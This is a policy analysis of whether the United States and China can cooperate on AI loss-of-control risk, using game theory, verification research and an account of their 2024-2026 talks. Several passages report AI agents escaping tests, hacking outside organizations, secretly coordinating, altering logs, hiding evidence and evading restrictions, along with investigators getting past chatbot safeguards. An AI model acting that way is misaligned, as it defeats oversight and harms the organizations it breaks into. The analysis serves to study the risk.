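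Recent public tests deal with misuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISSI and the company Scale AI developed to measure how much a model helps people with work that could be used for good or harm. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran covert tests on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards on each platform in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help an attacker.

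Neither test would reveal whether a model resists being switched off. CAISI may check for that privately, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published results on self-replication and strategic deception, so on this narrow point the Chinese state has more published work than the American one.

### What American companies did

The strongest American evidence of fear comes from companies. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face alerted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. An independent investigation found that the agents had communicated secretly and altered their activity logs. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. In September,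 OpenAI reported six more cases, including agents that hid evidence of what they had done and wrote instructions meant to free themselves from constraints.

Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model to allow more time to meet its safety standards, and says its new requirements slow releases.

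No Chinese developer is known to have made a comparable sacrifice. But OpenAI made this one, and it can reverse it at any time. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust Washington would learn little from it about what the American government would accept, particularly while the president was calling for more speed.

### How much leaders' words prove

China's leaders express more worry about losing control of AI than American leaders do, possibly because Xi really is more worried than Trump. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing is growing more concerned about loss of control and is watching the American incidents "very closely".

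Another possible explanation is that leaders' words are a poor guide to what their governments will do, and Trump's record supports it. Someone who had read only his September posts would not have expected the accord he signed two weeks later. Trump sounded less worried than his government acted, and the mismatch could run the other way for Xi.

Each leader's stance suits his country's position in AI. Trump argues that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. Xi has less to lose by calling for caution because China is behind, and doing so helps Chinese diplomats argue that the most dangerous work is happening in America. Xi may be sincere, but the contrast with Trump adds almost no evidence that China ranks the risk high enough to act on it.

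The White House does not want to slow AI development, but a Chinese advocate of working with America could easily compile a list of genuine quotations, like MIRI's, that could lead a reader in Beijing to think it does. The list might include Senator Bernie Sanders, who said that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. It could quote Altman, who wrote that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. It could also quote Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned against a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA. Or it could cite a September poll, reported in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

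### Whether American evidence is easier to read

The comparison may be unfair to the United States, because Americans hear much more about their own side's failures. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it, outside investigators examined what the agents had done, and former officials told reporters about the trouble at CAISSI. Chinese companies do not have to make serious cyber incidents public, and a Chinese regulator might have stopped a dangerous model without any foreigner finding out.

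Hearing nothing is therefore weaker evidence about China than about the United States. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government has held back a model for fear of losing control, and would hear about such a case 90 per cent of the time in the United States but only 30 per cent of the time in China. If the observer hears nothing, the chance falls to about 9 per cent for the United States and 41 per cent for China. The reporting rates are invented, but any large gap between them has the same effect. The same reasoning applies to accidents, so a lack of reports from China could mean unreported recklessness as well as unreported caution.

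The objection is weaker against the evidence on leaders' statements and national law. Xi's speeches are public, and a regulator can't easily enforce a general rule that companies have never seen. Chinese officials can give individual companies private instructions, but the lack of a published duty to test for loss of control is fairly good evidence that no general duty exists. However, outsiders can't judge well how much China tests, spends or holds back in private.

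American evidence has also become harder to obtain. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finished the testing framework but kept it secret, and CAISI's safety reports have stopped. A free press can expose these gaps, but it can't supply the missing test results. Anyone who wants to know whether federal testers have found American models resisting control now depends largely on leaks and on what the companies choose to publish.

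## Whether shared fear is enough for cooperation

Shared fear of losing control of AI makes cooperation easier, but it isn't enough. Two governments can both want to avoid a race and still race because each expects the other to. The fourth premise therefore depends on how much each government trusts the other to hold back, as well as on how much it fears losing control.

Proponents often compare the situation to the Cold War. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that the United States and the Soviet Union found shared interests partly because both thought a nuclear launch by misunderstanding would be devastating, and it presents frontier AI safety as today's equivalent. The comparison is imperfect because neither superpower stood to gain from such a launch, while the research that might lead to a runaway AI might also make a country richer and stronger.

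### How much trust fear can replace

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to restrain itself, and otherwise prefers to race. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to hold back frontier AI without knowing what the other will do. In this example, the payoffs are invented and higher is better. Each country gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 because it falls behind, while the other gets 3 because it wins the lead but might lose control of what it builds.

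Let *p* be the chance, in one government's opinion, that the other will hold back. Its expected payoffs are:

- holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or *p* is above 2/3, where *p* is the chance that the other government also holds back. A government that puts that chance at 60 per cent should race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

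The table shows how the answer changes with the payoffs.

| Case | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Race alone | Both race | Hold back if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| More fear | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| More fear, including of the rival's accidents | 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Extreme fear | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A bigger prize for racing alone | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | No value is high enough |

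With more fear, the government that saw a 60 per cent chance that its rival would hold back should now hold back too. Smith (2026) follows this logic in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, writing that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". But fear reduces the trust needed by less if the government also fears its rival's accidents, because even if it holds back alone, it could still be harmed by a system that escapes abroad. Fear removes the need for trust only when a government thinks joining a race would be as bad as falling behind in one.

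If racing alone is worth 5, even complete trust isn't enough, because a country that is certain the other will hold back does best by racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Alex Capri described to CBS News. Washington and Beijing could both fear losing control and still face this dilemma if they think the prize for winning is large enough.

Nobody knows the real payoffs, but China's may be closer to the starting case than to the fearful ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings reports that Chinese companies think rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off because they have less computing power. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, asks why they would agree to slow down for a crisis they don't consider imminent. According to Mint's *AI race*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks".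 If he is right, China might not be frightened enough to stop until it gets closer to the danger.

The other side's fear also has to be believable. American officials who think Beijing is pretending to worry should expect it to race, however worried it really is. Xi's speeches may raise their estimate of *p*, but shouldn't raise it much, because he could easily say the same things without being worried.

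### Nobody can yet check a limit reliably

If each government could check what the other was doing, it would need less trust, and the risk of being caught would discourage secret racing. But current methods of checking would probably not work well against a government determined to cheat.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody is running a hidden one. They could do this in six ways:

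- security features inside AI chips, which could log what the chips do;
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, electricity use, to check that the declared work accounts for all of it;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

In principle, each of the six verification methods could work without the others, so a government that cheated would have to defeat them all. But Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip features, data taps and sensors until researchers substantially improve them. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but they only work if someone in a secret project is willing to expose it. An engineer in either country who told foreign inspectors about a secret laboratory would probably risk prosecution for espionage.

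Hidden data centres are the hardest part of verifying a limit on AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably spot AI data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a centre of that size could match the training of China's largest known model (about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations) in roughly two months. A centre just small enough to escape the satellites could therefore still break a serious limit.

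The research group Epoch AI has identified large data centres that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Governments could find more, because Epoch relied on public sources and wasn't looking for small sites. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

The problem would get worse if training needed less computing power, because a smaller hidden data centre would then be enough. A treaty might therefore also have to limit research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including automated code reviews and sting operations. But a banned idea is probably even harder to find than a banned chip, because a researcher can memorise it.

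The best reply is that checks don't have to be perfect. New chips are fairly easy to track because only ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to search for those already in use. If inspectors had doubts about a known data centre, they could insist that its operator switch it off, which is much easier to confirm than what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether such measures are technically possible, not whether Washington or Beijing would accept them.

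Inspectors also only need to catch cheating early enough for the other country to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how early that is. In the main example, the leading country is six months ahead when both pause. A follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that started cheating two years in would need less than six months.

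As the time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. It could last until month 25.5 if the two countries also carried out matching, verified safety research, or until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause couldn't begin. Gan discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a five-year pause.

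These dates rest on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, so they are not forecasts. The more useful result is that a pause gets harder to police over time if computing power keeps growing. An agreement could slow this by also limiting new chips, but both countries would then have to give up more. Gan finds that even with good monitoring, both countries racing remains a stable outcome. Verification can make restraint reasonable, but neither government will hold back unless it expects the other to do the same.

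### Each side suspects the other's proposals

An offer to hold back can look like a trick to make the other side hold back alone, which is the worst outcome in the starting game. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, writes in Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* that the Chinese are "inherently skeptical of US risk-reduction proposals". He recalls that the two countries took more than a year to agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle few reasonable people would dispute. An earlier meeting in Geneva on AI risks produced no significant results.

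According to Chan, China worries that America will use AI to improve the cyber and military weapons it aims at China, and America has the same worry about China. Both can be right. A government may sincerely fear runaway AI and also want to slow its rival, so proof that its fear is sincere wouldn't rule out the other motive.

A proponent can reply that some help is useful whatever the motive. Thorbecke reports in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Calif, a Californian security company, used AI to develop an attack that could take over a WeChat account within seconds. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the flaws. Tencent didn't need to trust Calif's intentions, because its engineers could examine the flaws themselves. Governments could exchange some warnings on the same basis. This doesn't help much with limits on AI development, though, because one government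 can't immediately test another's promise not to train a model.

Some Chinese proponents of cooperation want Washington to change its attitude as well. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, says safety is one of the few areas where constructive engagement is still possible, but that treating China only as a strategic rival risks leaving less room for it. If Beijing made this change a condition, even modest projects could wait a long time, including ones that don't require it, such as fixing a reported flaw in WeChat.

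### A freeze favours the country that is ahead

A country may reject a deal that would benefit both sides if its rival would benefit more. Scholars of international relations call this a problem of relative gains. If the United States and China stopped developing frontier AI tomorrow, both would be safer, but the United States would keep its lead.

The starting game ignores this, because it gives each country 4 when both hold back. Suppose a freeze is worth only 3 to China because China would stay in second place. Holding back then gives China 3*p*, while racing still gives it 2 + *p*. China could never do better by holding back, even if it were certain that America would. With the payoffs for more fear, China should hold back if *p* is above 1/2. A country that is behind might therefore accept an unequal freeze if it is frightened enough. America could also compensate China with concessions,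 for example on chips.

American officials may not think they need to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and cybersecurity preserve the American lead. But that lead would not by itself stop an American system from escaping. It would help mainly if American developers used the extra time to be careful.

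Gan answers the relative-gains objection by arguing that a pause doesn't weaken either country relative to the other. Both countries reduce the risk of catastrophe, save money on development, and can continue safety research. This is a good answer for a country that mainly fears falling further behind, but it is less convincing for one that expects to catch up, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up.

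The two governments could instead agree on a ceiling that neither has reached, so that China could catch up and both would stop at the same level. This is fairer than a freeze, but the United States would have to give up its lead. A ceiling may also be harder to police, because closer rivals have less warning of cheating. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

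*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty, which would limit development only when a threat such as loss of control gets too close. Neither country would have to give up anything until then, so each could sign without first settling who was ahead. But they would have to agree in advance on how to recognize when that point had been reached. The leading country would probably reach it first, and would have a strong incentive to deny it.

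### The two may not fear the same thing

Washington and Beijing could agree to prevent "loss of control" but mean different things by it. Sheehan and Singer found that one Chinese framework used the phrase both for runaway AI and for terrorists learning to make weapons. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social harm, such as deepfakes of leaders and chatbots that make users dependent, than about AI threatening humanity's existence. If so, a government could appear frightened in the assurance game without fearing the race itself. Beijing can deal with deepfakes and dependent users through its own rules, whatever American laboratories do.

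The best reply is that the two sets of fears overlap, and the overlap seems to be growing. Chan reports that a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the escapes of American models. The official was presumably Wang Lihong, so Chan's report makes the summary of her list of risks more credible. Chan adds that neither country wants autonomous systems to accidentally hack its companies.

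Two governments can also support the same rule for different reasons. Beijing might want AI agents to stay inside their test environments because an escaped agent could damage WeChat, while Washington might worry about damage to a power grid. They would only have to agree on which events break the rule, such as an agent entering another company's network or copying itself onto an outside server, and wouldn't need to agree on why those events happened.

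That kind of agreement is weakest when an incident causes no immediate damage. An agent that copies itself without harming anyone mainly alarms people who fear losing control, and a government worried about hacking might see no reason to report it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two governments to discuss loss of control directly in their AI dialogue. That would be a good way to learn whether they mean the same thing by it.

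### Proposals that need less trust

Several researchers avoid most of these obstacles by proposing cooperation that is less demanding than a limit on frontier AI. Under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China would exchange some of what they learn from making their own systems safer. He calls trust between them "unrealistic and unnecessary". The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) similarly argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it doesn't trust China, share frontier models or slow down.

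Sheehan would have the two sides share ways of testing whether a model can, for example, discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator. Some of this knowledge also helps developers build more capable models, so he would weigh each technique's gain in safety against its gain in capability. He thinks America would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

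The talks would also show each government how well the other understands the danger. An official can easily claim to take a risk "very seriously", but it is harder to answer detailed questions about tests that nobody has designed. Sheehan thinks that without the talks, each side would assume the other was ignoring safety. In the game, better information could change *p* without either government having to take the other's word.

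He also thinks Washington should refuse to loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety work, because a government that acts only to win a concession won't do the work properly. This argument makes sense for testing, which takes continuous effort. It is less persuasive for a limit on training, because China would need to stop doing something, and even a reluctant partner could do that.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine which safety work rivals could share without helping each other too much. They assess four kinds of work for the risk that joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage.

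- **Verification methods** are relatively suitable, because they mostly confirm claims that a country has already made. The main danger is that a rival could build in a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Developing the methods in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make this harder.
- **Shared protocols**, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting models from theft, are also suitable. They mostly write down what both sides already know.
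- **Infrastructure** is riskier. Rivals could use a shared computing cluster for safety experiments, but also to build more capable systems.
- **Evaluations** can reveal how to get the best performance from a model. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models.

Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas for cooperation, while Sheehan thinks testing is among the most valuable things to share. They disagree less than it seems, because Sheehan accepts that officials could discuss general approaches to testing if technical exchanges are too risky, and Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in evaluations of non-sensitive abilities. Officials could explain how they decide that a model is too dangerous to release without sharing the questions they use to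 test it. Bucknall and colleagues include people from the Safe AI Forum and Carnegie, so their support for cooperation isn't independent of the support from those organizations.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* proposes that the two governments look for common ground on preventing the use of AI in biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They could do this without agreeing about runaway AI. Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, suggests joint research, incident reporting and tests that try to break models' safeguards, none of which would require the two countries to have the same laws.

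In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) argues for reporting AI incidents through an early-warning system rather than a symbolic line between two capitals modeled on the Cold War hotline. A few states hold nuclear weapons, in known places and under clear chains of command, but most AI risk isn't concentrated like that. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. A dangerous flaw in a popular model could therefore appear first in a country that built neither the model nor the chips.

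Kendra Schaefer's warning about COVID-19 applies to this comparison. But other countries may notice the first cases of losing control of AI themselves, as they might with a disease, which makes concealment less useful.

| Proposal | Level of cooperation | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan's safety in parallel | 1 and 3 | Little, because each country acts in its own interest |
| Yang's early-warning approach | 2 | Some, because each must expect honest and prompt reports |
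| Work against misuse (Tech Policy Press) | 3 | Little, if neither side reveals its own weapons research |
| Shared protocols (Bucknall and colleagues) | 3 | Little |
| Joint research on verification (Bucknall and colleagues) | 3, in preparation for 5 | Some, because of possible hidden flaws |
| Shared clusters and sensitive tests (Bucknall and colleagues) | 3 | A lot |
| A conditional treaty | 4 and 5 | A lot, until checks improve |

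Most of the proposals that need little trust leave both countries free to race. They make a race less dangerous, which could also make restraint harder. If better safety methods moved the payoffs from the "more fear" case back to the starting case, each country would get 2 instead of 1 when both raced, but the trust needed for restraint would rise from 1/3 to 2/3. That is still a good trade if the two countries were going to race anyway, but a bad one if they had been close to agreeing on a limit, which nothing they have said in public suggests.

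## What happened when the two governments talked

American and Chinese officials can meet and talk about AI, but they have not yet shown that they can keep the talks going or run a channel for warning each other of incidents. The fifth premise, that the two governments can carry out cooperation, therefore has decent support at level one (talking) and little at higher levels. The main exception is a 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons, which seems to have required neither side to give anything up.

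### Woodside and Geneva

In November 2023, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel between the two capitals. The leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue.

Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegates soon turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as an American effort to hold China back. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV gives a blander account in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), in which the two sides discussed AI's technological risks and global governance. Both accounts could be true, since the Chinese delegates could have dismissed the American worries during that discussion.

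The Geneva meeting is the most direct evidence of what Chinese officials have told American ones in private about losing control of AI, and it suggests that the Chinese officials didn't share the fear in 2024. But the four people who described it are unnamed, and they were probably American, since they also described the US delegation's high hopes. Delegates may play down a danger at a first meeting if admitting it would invite demands. The meeting also took place a year before Xi called AI's risks unprecedented.

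Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, gives two explanations for the Chinese reaction. Chinese officials were suspicious, he says, because they tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap". They were also "not as AGI-pilled as the United States", meaning less convinced that AI would soon match humans at everything and transform the world. China was concentrating on using AI in its economy, so Sullivan thinks misalignment and loss of control seemed "a bit abstract" to its officials.

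Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. If he is right, the Chinese may have dismissed the danger as a bargaining position. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and then wins concessions for it. Some in Washington now think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization.

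These explanations lead to different expectations. If the danger seemed abstract in 2024, real accidents should have changed Chinese minds. If Chinese officials feared a trap, accidents would matter less than an American offer that didn't hold China back. And if they already understood the danger, as Remler suspects, they would probably keep asking about chips whatever happened. The first explanation fits best, because Beijing became more willing to talk in 2026, after a series of alarming events at American companies. But by then tighter chip controls had given it another reason to want Washington's attention.

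### The Lima agreement

Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to CCTV, they also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than the wording both governments accepted. Command and control includes early warning and communications, and a military could use AI for both while a person still decided whether to launch.

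Lima is a level-four result, since each side accepted a limit. But the agreement gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance, and neither is known to have cancelled a weapon because of it. It also concerns a danger other than runaway AI. A government that automates its nuclear launches gives up control by choice, and it can keep control by not automating them. Fear of accidental nuclear war, which is much older than modern AI, is enough to explain the agreement.

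Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" and says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that they "didn't seem particularly interested".

### Why the talks started again

CCTV's history of the talks lists nothing between Lima and May 2026. In those eighteen months, Xi warned the Politburo about AI's risks and a Chinese standards committee wrote at length about losing control of AI. Chinese officials were expressing more worry in public, but the two governments did nothing together, which Sullivan attributes to a lack of American interest. A proponent of working with China could fairly say that this supports the argument, because fear can bring the two governments together only if both of them feel it.

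Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely, changed Washington's mind. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that before Trump's visit to Beijing, alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. But people in government and industry saw Mythos mainly as a cyberweapon that could break into banks, government databases and health systems, so the alarm that restarted the talks was at least as much about hacking as about loss of control.

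The change also seems to have come from top leaders. In the same week, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A few days later, according to the South China Morning Post (2026), China's Foreign Ministry said that the two leaders had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue. The headline of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is about deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' summaries of the summit and found that Washington was advertising deals while Beijing was advertising a doctrine, and that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.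 Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

### AI in the trade talks

The governments held their dialogue four months after agreeing to it in May. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi came to Washington. It also reported a common view among Chinese commentators that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. The suspicion Sullivan describes therefore persisted, at least in the Chinese press.

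The first exchange took place on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The trade truce, then due to expire on 10 November, topped the agenda, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Washington was also pressing for rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that the officials discussed setting up a channel for AI concerns.

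Chinese state media called the talks candid and constructive, the usual words for such meetings (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), Bessent said that the two sides wanted to reach a common understanding of the main AI risks, such as runaway agents (失控智能體), and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent's mention of runaway agents is the clearest sign that loss of control was on the agenda, though it comes from the American side.

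One advantage of putting AI into the trade talks is that Bessent and He meet regularly and have direct access to their leaders. The AI dialogue therefore doesn't depend on a separate group of diplomats who might never meet again, as happened after Geneva. But trade negotiators are used to trading concessions. China could offer progress on AI safety in return for chips, or Washington could hold it back until China shipped more magnets. Trade officials also don't know how to test a model for signs that it resists shutdown.

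### What the leaders announced in Washington

Xi's visit produced the two most important results on AI so far, a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications but made no major breakthroughs at the summit.

The Chinese and American accounts of September match closely, which isn't true of the other two summits that year.

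| Summit in 2026 | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | "Constructive exchanges" on AI; the governments will hold a dialogue | A fact sheet with a headline about economic deals |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meeting next in November; a channel for AI incidents | The same, except that AI is "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi wants both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control; Trump wants more cooperation on AI | No written account the day after; Bessent said on television that humans must be involved in major military decisions |

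In September, the two governments differed only over what to call the technology. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", while the Chinese Foreign Ministry kept writing "AI". Trump then signed an order requiring the US government to use the new term. CCTV reported the order a week later, in a programme that otherwise called the technology 人工智能 (artificial intelligence).

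Chinese officials presented the dialogue as part of the wider relationship. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. He called this a way to spread AI's benefits and build "strategic stability" between the countries, and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

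A commentary from the state-run site China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), is a better guide to what Chinese readers were told about the dialogue's purpose. It lists disinformation, leaks of private data, biased algorithms and malicious use as the risks that make governance necessary. It doesn't list runaway AI, but it does call for AI to stay under human control and for the two countries to discuss how to keep systems safe and controllable. It also criticizes technological and trade barriers.

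### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House didn't explain what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

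It is also uncertain whether the channel exists. Kevin Rudd, whom CCTV introduced as head of the Asia Society, told the broadcaster by early October that he understood it was already running. But in November, according to Sputnik, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the Shenzhen summit that the details were not yet settled. Bessent is in a better position to know than Rudd, who may have heard about a temporary contact between officials or been too optimistic.

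Experts disagree about what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and would get warnings about nuclear command systems to the leaders quickly.

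The choice between these definitions matters a lot for loss of control. Triolo's definition would include an agent that broke into a foreign server and did no damage, while Chan's would probably exclude it, even if the agent had used the server to copy itself.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries develop a shared vocabulary for AI risks. A common list of terms would be modest work, somewhere between levels two and three, but the channel needs one because the two sides could otherwise report quite different things as *anquan* incidents. It is encouraging that the proposal comes from an institute with these links, since the security services have more reason than most to object to sharing information with Washington.

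Each government also has to hear about an incident before it can tell the other. Triolo says both first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other country and technical staff to do the work. China has such a rule for serious cyber incidents, but the United States has no federal one for frontier AI. Even with a rule, a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI at first failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

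Christopher LaRoche writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it isn't clear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company, enters the network of a Chinese power company and alters the logs. Washington calls Beijing to say it was an accident. It would say the same after a deliberate attack, so the statement alone proves little. The call would be more convincing if it came before Chinese engineers had noticed anything, because an attacker would have no reason to reveal itself. It would also help if the American company handed over records that the engineers could compare with their own. A channel that carries only officials' assurances would be least useful in the cases both governments fear most.

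### Bessent and Rubio in November

Bessent expressed his hope of exchanging testing methods in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He also said that the United States had begun "important work" with China by setting up the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

At about the same time, reporters asked the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, whether there had been serious discussions on AI safeguards since the last summit. He said there had been conversations "at a technical level", but "we don't have anything to announce". According to the Indian news agency IANS, he added that each side had heard the other's perspective and that it was "still a work in progress".

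The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance. Bessent was describing what he expected to happen, and Rubio was describing what had happened so far, which was only talks. Rubio's account is the better guide to the level of cooperation, because Bessent runs the dialogue and has an interest in its success, while Rubio had nothing obvious to gain by playing it down. Neither government had publicized any meetings between technical experts, but if these were already taking place, they would be an improvement on Geneva.

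### The chip rule

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been getting round the existing controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the summit.

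China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. But the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting includes a promise to cooperate on AI and doesn't mention chips. Xi said only that the two sides should constructively manage differences they couldn't resolve for now. In Geneva, the Chinese delegates had turned the conversation from AI risk to chips. Beijing had a much more immediate complaint about chips by the time of the Shenzhen meeting, but the AI talks survived at least the first few days of a dispute that might have ended them.

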